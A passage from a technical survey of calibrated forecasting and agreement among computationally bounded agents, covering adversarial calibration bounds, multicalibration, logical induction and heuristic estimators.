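| Standard deviation of the noise | Typical gap at most | Chance of a gap above 0.2 at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | no useful bound |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

The guaranteed gap can be much larger than the noise, and the noise must fall to a hundredth of its size to cut the guaranteed typical gap to a tenth. Guaranteeing that the agents are eventually within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability requires noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.001.

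In many conversations, the final estimates should be much closer than this. If the noise is independent from round to round and Alice knows its average, she can average many reports of Bob's estimate as it settles down. The errors cancel in the long run, and the agents converge to exactly the same estimate. Averaging does not help if the same error affects every message.

However, the theorem does not bound the number of rounds. Aaronson's smoothed protocol has such a bound, but its agents add the noise themselves to hide their sampling errors.

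### Misreporting and the cost of computing

The agents' common prior includes the noise, so they must know its distribution. A known bias does no harm, because the listener can subtract it. But if Bob secretly adds 0.1 to every estimate he reports, and Alice has no evidence of her own and believes he is honest, her estimate will end up 0.1 above his. Because his distortion is constant, its variance is zero, and the formula would wrongly predict perfect agreement. The same problem arises if Bob chooses his reports strategically to move Alice's opinion and she misjudges his strategy. The theorem does not cover what agents would want to report or whether they would have a reason to be honest.

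It also requires every estimate to be an exact Bayesian posterior before the channel adds noise. A bounded agent's calculation error could count as noise in the message she sends, but she would also have to interpret the replies without error. Linardi's *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation* (2017) adds random noise to the agents' calculations in the standard protocol. With this noise, the public result is sometimes no closer than the common prior to the estimate the agents would reach by pooling their information.

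Noise can also make the exact calculation harder. If Alice's announcement might be off by any amount, Bob can no longer rule out states as he did in the nine-state example, so he has to keep every state and adjust its probability after each message. Pawlowitsch and colleagues bound how far apart the resulting estimates can be, but not how much computation the agents need to find them.

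## How well a single limited forecaster can be calibrated

The agents in the previous sections tried to match or approximate a perfect Bayesian's estimates, which often took a prohibitive amount of computation. Calibration is a lower standard. If there are few possible outcomes, a forecaster can meet it with a few simple calculations a day, whatever the weather turns out to be.

### Forecasting against an adversary

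Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) showed that a Bayesian expects to be calibrated. But Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) proved that no choice of prior guarantees calibration.

Researchers therefore look for methods that work for every possible sequence of outcomes. They imagine a game that lasts T days. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and an adversary decides whether it rains. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and outcomes, but must choose before seeing that day's forecast.

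If the method is deterministic, the adversary can work out today's forecast anyway. It can then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. It never rains on days with a forecast of 70%, for example, and every forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from the observed frequency.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that the forecaster can beat the adversary by choosing her forecasts partly at random. If she tosses a coin to decide between 49% and 51%, the adversary can't make it rain only on the 49% days, so in the long run it rains about equally often after either forecast. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) recalls that journals kept rejecting the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

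### Why a calibrated method exists

Hart gives a short proof in two steps. In the first step, the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy and therefore the true chance of rain each day. She rounds it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values and announces the result.

Her average error comes from rounding and chance. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2N). If she uses each value on about T/N days, the number of rainy days among them typically differs from its expectation by at most ½√(T/N). Summing this over the N values and dividing by T gives a chance error of ½√(N/T). When T is N³, that is also 1/(2N), so her average error is typically at most 1/N. Reducing the error to 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, and reducing it to one point takes a million.

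In the second step, the forecaster no longer knows the adversary's strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to games in which each player has finitely many plans. In such a game, if a player has a good reply to every plan of her opponent, including randomized ones, then she also has a single randomized plan that is good against all of them. The first step showed that the forecaster always has a good reply, so one randomized method keeps her calibrated against every adversary.

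The proof gives no practical way to find this method. A plan specifies a forecast for every possible history, so the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with T. Bounded agents need an explicit method, and several exist. In Dean Foster's method, the forecaster records, for each probability she can forecast, whether it has rained more or less often than she said. She then randomizes between two neighboring probabilities where the error changes sign.

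### The best possible rate

For each forecast value, there may be a gap between the number of rainy days and the number that the forecasts implied. The calibration error over T days is the sum of these gaps. The weather forecaster in the first section said 80% on 30 days, which implies 24 rainy days, but it rained on 27. Her other forecast values had no gap, so her calibration error was 3.

Hart's argument gives an upper bound of order T^(2/3) on the expected calibration error, the same rate that Foster and Vohra had established. If the adversary tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains, the number of rainy days typically differs from T/2 by order √T, which gives a lower bound of Ω(√T). Neither bound improved for two decades, until Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis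 and colleagues, 2024) then improved both bounds.

Qiao and Valiant's bound came from a game that Dagan and colleagues later modified. The game starts with a row of n empty cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, writes a plus or a minus in it. The labeler may also erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. The pointer wants many signs to remain at the end, and the labeler wants few.

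Each cell represents a small range of probabilities, and each sign represents an error that has built up there. A plus at 70% means it has rained on more than 70% of the days with that forecast. If the forecaster knows that the true chance today is only 60%, it can still forecast 70%, and on average this will cancel some of the earlier error because rain is less likely than the forecast says. The labeler may therefore erase pluses to the right.

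Dagan and colleagues proved that the forecaster can beat T^(2/3) if the labeler can always limit the number of signs that survive after n rounds to order n^(1−ε), for some fixed ε above zero. They then found a labeler strategy that does this. To get the improvement, the forecaster must sometimes announce a probability it does not believe. As Hart notes, a forecaster who honestly rounds the true chance needs on the order of N³ days if that chance varies uniformly between 0 and 1.

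The proof did not give a value for the improvement, and because it used the minimax theorem, it did not give an efficient method either. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a forecaster that runs in polynomial time. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent, about 0.66294.

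| Source | Bound on calibration error | Value for a million days, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | at most T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at least T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant | at least T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Fair coin | at least T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The true exponent could lie anywhere between 0.54389 and 0.66294. The lower bound holds even if the adversary must fix the whole sequence of outcomes before the first forecast.

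### Distance to calibration

Calibration error can jump when the forecasts barely change. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain on each of T days, when it rains on exactly half of them. Her calibration error is zero. If she adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every value occurs only once, so each forecast is compared with a single day's outcome and differs from it by about 1/2. Her calibration error is then about T/2.

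Distance to calibration avoids this problem. It is the smallest total change to the daily forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it stays close to zero, because we could move every forecast back to 50%.

Qiao and Letian Zheng proved in 2024 that some method keeps the expected distance to calibration to order √T, but finding it meant solving a game of doubly exponential size. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a deterministic algorithm simple enough to run by hand.

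The forecaster chooses each forecast from the values 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. She keeps records for an imaginary rival who sees the outcome before choosing between two neighboring values. For each value, the running error is the sum of the rival's forecasts at that value minus the number of those days on which it rained. Every morning the forecaster finds two neighboring values where the lower one's running error is zero or less and the upper one's is zero or more, and she announces either value. She then records the upper value as the rival's forecast if it rains and the lower value if it stays dry.

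Here are four days with m = 4.

| Day | Neighboring values | Weather | Rival's forecast | Running error at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.75 | rain | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 and 1 | dry | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.75 | rain | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.75 | dry | 0.5 | +0.5 |

A suitable pair always exists, because the running error at 0 is never positive and the running error at 1 is never negative. Rain lowers a running error that was zero or more, and a dry day raises one that was zero or less. Each change is at most 1, so no running error exceeds 1 in absolute value. There are m + 1 values, so the rival's calibration error is at most m + 1.

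The forecaster's number is within 1/m of the rival's every day, so the two differ by at most T/m in total over T days. Distance to calibration never exceeds calibration error, so the rival's is at most m + 1 and the forecaster's is at most T/m + m + 1. Setting m to √T makes this bound 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 days the bound is 201, or about two percentage points a day, and the forecaster scans 101 numbers each day.

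The algorithm is deterministic, so the adversary described earlier can still hold its calibration error at T/2 or more. For example, the adversary might make it rain whenever the forecast is 49% and stay dry whenever the forecast is 51%. But if the two forecasts occur equally often, moving each by one percentage point to 50% makes them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is small.

Ji and Gu, who developed parts of their proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, showed in November 2026 that no method can reduce the error below order √T. Letting a fair coin decide whether it rains is not enough to prove this, because Qiao and Zheng had found that the forecaster can make up for earlier errors. When it has rained more often than she forecast, she can say slightly more than 50% for a while and catch up. Her error, by a closely related measure, then grows far more slowly than √T.

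Ji and Gu's adversary keeps the forecaster from closing the gap between forecast and actual rain without making new errors. When it has rained more than forecast, the adversary raises the chance of rain above 50%, so she must forecast an even higher chance to catch up. When it has rained less than forecast, the adversary lowers the chance below 50%, so she must forecast an even lower one. Her forecasts become systematically too extreme, which is itself a failure of calibration. If she instead lets the gap grow to √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, or never again, so that the gap cannot shrink.

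This settles the order of growth but leaves a wide range for the constant. Over 10,000 days, the proof guarantees an expected distance of at least about 3, while the algorithm's upper bound is 201.

A small distance to calibration may also not be enough for someone who acts on the forecasts. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, describe a planner whose outdoor picnic earns $100 on a dry day and loses $900 on a wet one. She should hold the picnic only if the chance of rain is below 10%. Suppose the forecast is 9.9% on ten rainy days and 10.1% on ninety dry ones. Moving every forecast to 10% would calibrate them perfectly, so the distance is at most 0.1. But the planner holds the picnic only on the ten rainy days and loses $9,000. The calibration error is about 18. If the calibration error were small relative to the number of days, she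 would do about as well in the long run as if she had followed the better of two fixed policies, always holding the picnic or always canceling.

### Many possible outcomes

Calibration becomes much harder when the forecaster must give a probability for each of d possible outcomes. Until 2025, the known methods needed roughly (1/ε)^d days to reach an average error of ε, about one day for each point in a fine enough grid of forecasts.

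Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, connected this problem to finding Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which may be random. The problems that reduce to finding such equilibria form a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them all.

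Suppose a forecaster predicts the moves of two players. Each day both players see the forecast, and each chooses a best response to the other's predicted play. If the forecaster is calibrated, the moves that follow a given forecast match it on average. Since those moves are best responses to the forecast, the forecast must be close to a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The forecast from a randomly chosen day would then usually be an approximate Nash equilibrium.

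A player's best response can change abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, so Hazan and Kakade smooth the players' responses. They use weak calibration, which groups nearby forecasts together. Deterministic forecasters can achieve it. Their theorem implies that if a forecaster could achieve weak calibration in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, randomized algorithms could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

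In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) points out that the hardness result depends on the forecaster being deterministic, since the players must know the forecast before they move. The result also concerns very high accuracy, such as ε = 1/d³. Peng found a randomized method that needs about d^(1/ε²) days, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is polynomial in d for a fixed ε.

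The method uses simple forecasters, each reporting how often each outcome has occurred within its own time window. The windows range from very long to very short, and the method picks one forecaster at random each day. If long-run averages do badly, outcomes must differ considerably from one shorter period to the next, so each shorter period is more predictable than the whole. Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, starts at no more than log d and cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of window lengths can do badly. A random choice among enough window lengths therefore has a small average error.

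In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri reduced the number of days to d^O(1/ε) for forecasting d events at once, such as rain in each of d cities. Earlier methods took a number of days exponential in d. Their method stores an average of past outcomes every day, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights.

| Outcomes | Tolerated error (the maximum is 2) | Grid | Peng | Fishelson and Mohri |
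|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10³⁰¹ days | 10¹² days | 10⁶ days |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ days | 10²⁰⁰ days | 10²⁰ days |

These figures ignore the constants in the exponents, which could change them enormously. The new methods help most when there are many outcomes and the accuracy is modest. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that if d is large enough, the number of days must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. The power in their proof is only 1/6, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is still large.

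### Calibration against a limited set of tests

A forecaster can be calibrated overall while ignoring information she has. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community, but they put members who are likely to repay at a disadvantage, even if the lender's data would identify those members.

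A forecaster can't be expected to be calibrated on every possible group, because one such group is exactly the people who will repay, and identifying it would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that a limited computation can identify, which may overlap. They call this multicalibration. Conversation calibration, discussed later, similarly groups occasions by the other party's last forecast.

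Computation is measured here by the size of a circuit, which is a network of simple logical operations. Suppose a circuit of size s can determine membership in each group, and each group contains at least a fraction γ of the population. Then a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)) can make predictions that are calibrated to within α on every group. This bound does not depend on how complicated the true probabilities are.

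The learning method starts with rough predictions and repeatedly corrects them. It looks for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are too high or too low on average, and shifts those predictions. Shifting the predictions for 2% of the population by 0.1, to the correct average, lowers the mean squared error by 0.0002. The mean squared error is between 0 and 1, so the method can make at most 5,000 corrections of this size. Aaronson's bound on the length of a conversation uses a similar argument about squares.

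But finding the next group to correct can be difficult. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning multicalibrated predictions is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which roughly means finding a rule that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance. A small multicalibrated predictor can therefore exist even when a bounded agent has no efficient way to find it.

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe the same standard in terms of tests. They use the predictions to generate artificial outcomes. For example, a patient with a predicted survival chance of 70% is marked as surviving with probability 0.7. The predictions pass if no test in a chosen class can tell these outcomes from real ones with an advantage of more than ε. This resembles Aaronson's referee test, but with limited rather than unlimited computing power.

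An agent's computational limits define what it could reasonably know. Suppose it is already determined which half of all patients will survive, but no efficient computation on their records can identify that half. Predicting 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test and is the best available answer for a bounded agent, although an observer with unlimited computing power might know each patient's fate.

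Tests of a forecaster are harder to pass when the tester has more access. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. If the board sees patients' files, predictions and outcomes, the requirement is essentially multicalibration, and a program of size O(s/ε²) can pass all tests of size s. If the board can also query the program about q patients of its choice, the known construction has size s × q^O(1/ε²). Under plausible assumptions, no program of polynomial size can pass all the tests with this extra access. Even without it, the program is larger than the tests by a factor of order 10,000 when ε is 0.01. An agent can therefore hope to pass tests set by critics with much less computing power than its own, but these results don't guarantee that it can pass tests set by critics with equal computing power.

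Multicalibration is also possible against an adversary, with an error of order T^(2/3)√(log G) for G groups, ignoring logarithmic factors in T. Going from a thousand groups to a million multiplies this bound by only about 1.4. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that T^(2/3) is unavoidable even with three groups, if they can depend on the forecast, which makes this kind of multicalibration strictly harder than plain calibration. In the proof, the forecaster learns the true chance of rain every day, and the groups separate forecasts well above that chance, well below it and close to it. Forecasts far from the true chance produce errors in the first two groups, so the forecaster cannot use them to cancel earlier errors.

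### Informativeness and single cases

A forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology to guarantee calibration against an adversary. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish an expert from someone following an uninformative procedure, such as the forecaster in the first section who said 40% every day.

The average squared error is a better measure because it is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, and the refinement part measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The forecaster in the first section's table has an error of 0.129, with 0.003 from calibration and 0.126 from refinement. The forecaster who always said 40% has an error of 0.24, all from refinement.

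Foster and Hart (2023) use the term calibeating for removing the calibration part of the squared error without losing the information in the forecasts. One way to do this is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain so far on days when the original forecaster gave the same forecast. In the table, her 80% would gradually become 90%, and the squared error would approach 0.126. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes this as gaining calibration without sacrificing expertise, though the procedure cannot add expertise that the original forecasts lacked.

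Calibration also does not determine individual predictions. A patient either survives for five years or does not, and if the records are detailed enough, no other patient has the same ones. Dwork and colleagues point out that we cannot even tell from observed outcomes whether the patient's true probability of survival was strictly between 0 and 1. Multicalibration narrows the range of acceptable predictions by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups, but its guarantees are still averages over groups.

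Dagan and colleagues give an example in which it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who predicts a 100% chance of rain in the first half and 0% in the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts 50% throughout. Their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day, so calibration alone does not make forecasters agree.

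## Logical induction: calibrated beliefs about mathematics

The forecasters in the previous section found out each day whether it had rained. A bounded agent can also be uncertain about something it could work out by thinking long enough, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements like this before anyone has proved or refuted them.

### Why ordinary probability theory fails here

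*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the difficulty to a basic law of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Every statement then implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. In the language of partitions, a mathematical truth holds in every possible state, so its probability is 1 in every cell. Hanson's agents disagreed about an average error, which is also the same in every state.

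The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem you don't can make a sure profit from you, so only someone who knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require their agent to be safe only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

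### The logical induction criterion

The agent's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets new prices, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

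A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

Some sentences can never be proved or refuted, so the traders cannot always wait for a payout. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence "true" or "false" in a way that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, judged only by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all plausible worlds and all days, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

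Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would be predictions of whether sentences are provable. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets unprovable sentences have prices above zero, and the prices of a sentence and its negation can still add up to $1.

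### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day their algorithm does the following:

1. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, with one more joining each day. To build the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible time limit and cuts off programs that run over.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
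3. It adds up the trades of all the copies, giving the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The result is one combined trader, which can never lose more than $2.
4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because trades change continuously with prices, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices one after another until it finds a set at which the trader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, the combined trader therefore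 gains at most $1.

This protects the market from every individual trader, because if any one trader could make unlimited profits, so could the combined trader. The combined trader contains a fixed fraction of each trader's budgeted copy, and the other copies together can lose at most $2.

Continuity also allows stable prices for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents.

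The algorithm is computable because each step finishes in finite time, but it is extremely slow. To test one set of prices for 100 sentences, it may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not meant for practical use.

### What the criterion guarantees

If the axioms are consistent, the guarantees below hold for every logical inductor, not just this algorithm. A decidable sentence is one that the axioms can prove or refute. Except in the first two rows, the theorems are about the price on day n of the n-th sentence in a list that a program can write out in polynomial time.

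| Property | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | none | The price of every sentence approaches a limit |
| Coherence in the limit | none | The limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences |
| Timely learning | Every sentence on the list is a theorem | The prices approach 1 |
| Calibration | The sentences are decidable, and infinitely many of the prices fall in a certain range | If the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value in that range |
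| Unbiasedness | The sentences are decidable, and a polynomial-time rule selects infinitely many of them, using prices if it likes | If the average error on the selected sentences converges, it converges to 0 |
| Unbiasedness with feedback | As above, and there is time to compute whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up | The average error converges to 0 |

The proof of each property describes a trader that would exploit any market lacking that property. For example, if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying near 40 and selling near 60 forever, so prices must converge.

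Timely learning means that prices can become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input still gives a proof for that input. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes little time to write, so its price on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take a billion years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

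When the fraction of true sentences does not converge, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the fraction comes arbitrarily close to the right range again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that starts with one sentence and continues in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000, and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false together. If the truth of each block is unpredictable, 50% is the right price for every sentence. But by the end of each block, that block makes up about 90% of the list so far, so the fraction of true sentences is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. The agent looks badly calibrated at these points even though its prices are sensible.

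Feedback solves this problem for selected sentences, because the agent can learn from each answer before it assigns a probability to the next sentence. In a talk also called *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) remarked that an agent seems to need calibration only on bets that pay off soon enough to avoid exploitation. The forecasters who faced an adversary had an easier task because they saw the weather every day. They also had error bounds for any given number of days, which logical inductors lack.

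### Far-out digits of π

An agent that cannot predict a digit of π should presumably assign probability 1/10 to the digit being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits at positions Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2), Ack(3,3) and so on, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its most common version, Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A sentence about one of these digits is short, because the position can be written as an expression like Ack(4,4) instead of in full.

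They call a list of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every selection rule of the kind in the table, the fraction of selected sentences that are true approaches p. They prove that the price of the n-th sentence on day n then approaches p. If the price of "this digit is a 7" kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could buy at those times, holding at most one unsettled share at once. After 1,000 shares had settled, it would have spent $70 and collected about $100.

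The prices in the π example therefore approach 1/10 if these digits are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, which is plausible but unproved. Each sentence's price moves to 0 or 1 once the inductor has had enough time to settle that sentence.

A probability of 1/10 is right in this example only because the positions are so remote that the agent has no quick way to do better. Known methods compute the n-th digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader could calculate that digit on day n. By timely learning, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n must then get close to 0 or 1, depending on the digit.

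### When two logical inductors agree

Two logical inductors, Alice and Bob, who use the same axioms will eventually agree on every sentence that the axioms can prove or refute, because both their probabilities approach 1 if it is provable and 0 if it is refutable. They don't need a common prior or any communication. They can also agree before a proof is found. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the probability that each of them assigns to the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For a sequence of decimal digits that neither can predict, the probability that each assigns to any particular value of the n-th digit on day n approaches 1/10.

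However, they can disagree about anything on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Bob could price every sentence at zero for the first million days and still meet the criterion.

There is also no general formula for how long agreement takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any target below 100%, a day after which the price must stay above the target if the sentence is a theorem. You could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, you will find a proof. If it is not, its price has a limit below 100%, so the price will eventually be below some target after that target's deadline. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no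 program can calculate the deadlines.

Alice and Bob may disagree forever about sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The price of such a sentence always has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. It cannot approach 0, because a trader could then buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

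The criterion does not determine the limit, which can depend on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob would both become confident that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each particular input. But the claim that it does so on every input is unprovable, and Alice's price for that claim might settle at 90% while Bob's settles at 60%. Each agent's limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds that fit the axioms, so Alice and Bob end up like two Bayesians with different priors.

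Differences in computing power can also cause disagreement. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if you look at a polynomial-time inductor only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit its prices on those days. A much faster agent could therefore recognize patterns long before a slower one, and their prices would differ in the meantime.

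### Predicting other agents

Logical inductors can also assign probabilities to what other programs will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with an opponent only if they can prove, within a set budget, that the opponent will cooperate. These programs treat an unfinished proof the same as no proof, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search continues.

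Such predictions do not guarantee good outcomes. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes a repeated game in which a much stronger inductor can simulate its opponent and predict nearly all of its moves. The players may then never converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Logical induction also doesn't provide a way to choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the choice of actions. Its agents repeatedly face decisions, such as bets on remote digits of π or games against each other, without knowing every logical consequence of what they know. The paper also proves which strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other.

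### Estimators that cannot foresee their own errors

Aaronson's bound on the length of a conversation relied on the fact that a Bayesian's expected future estimate equals her present one. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run. On any list of sentences that a program can write out quickly, the probability the inductor assigns to the n-th sentence on day n gets arbitrarily close to the probability it then expects to assign on a chosen later day. This theorem concerns the inductor's own future probabilities, so it does not constrain what Alice should expect Bob to say.

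In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want this property to hold exactly. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

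They propose a condition called iterated estimation. If the estimator has seen some of the arguments, its guess of its estimate after seeing more should equal its current estimate. For example, if its estimate is 90.5 after the first proof, it should expect its estimate after the second to be 90.5. Another condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error and its own estimates of other quantities. Otherwise it could use those estimates to correct the error.

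A logical inductor gives more weight to traders that have done well in the past, so its reasoning is inductive. A heuristic estimator is supposed to base its estimate only on the arguments it receives, much as a proof checker checks only the proof it is given.

Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation merely by recognizing when it is asked to guess its own later estimate and repeating its current estimate. They therefore also tried requiring that the estimator's errors average zero over a known distribution of similar expressions and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

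Even in fairly simple cases, it is hard to define an estimator that cannot predict its own errors. One natural method combines several rough estimates by linear regression, which requires knowing how strongly the estimates are correlated. For the expected product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities, Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the correlation between estimates can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no other exact method would be fast either. In another case, where regression was feasible, it sometimes gave negative estimates for a quantity that had to be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed and leave open how to define such an estimator.

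## Agreement between calibrated forecasters who are not Bayesian

Aaronson's bound of 1/(δε²) messages applies to agents who share a prior and update it perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, obtains essentially the same bound for agents who may have no prior. They only have to be calibrated in a way that takes account of what the other party has just said, which a simple program can do. However, this guarantee covers most conversations in a very long series, whereas Aaronson's covers a single conversation.

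### A conversation every day

The motivating example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but she notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day a new patient arrives, and the doctor and the model both predict an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a treatment will work (1 if it does, 0 if not).

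In the standard protocol, the model outputs a forecast first and the doctor replies with her own. They take turns until two successive forecasts differ by less than ε. The outcome is then revealed to both, and the next day begins. The theory assumes nothing about where the patients come from, so an adversary could choose them.

### Conversation calibration

Take one of the doctor's rounds and two numbers, v′ and v. Collect all the days on which the model said v′ and the doctor then replied v in that round. She is conversation-calibrated if, for every round and every such pair,

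sum of (v − outcome) over those days = 0.

The average outcome on those days is exactly v. The model has to meet the same condition whenever it replies to the doctor.

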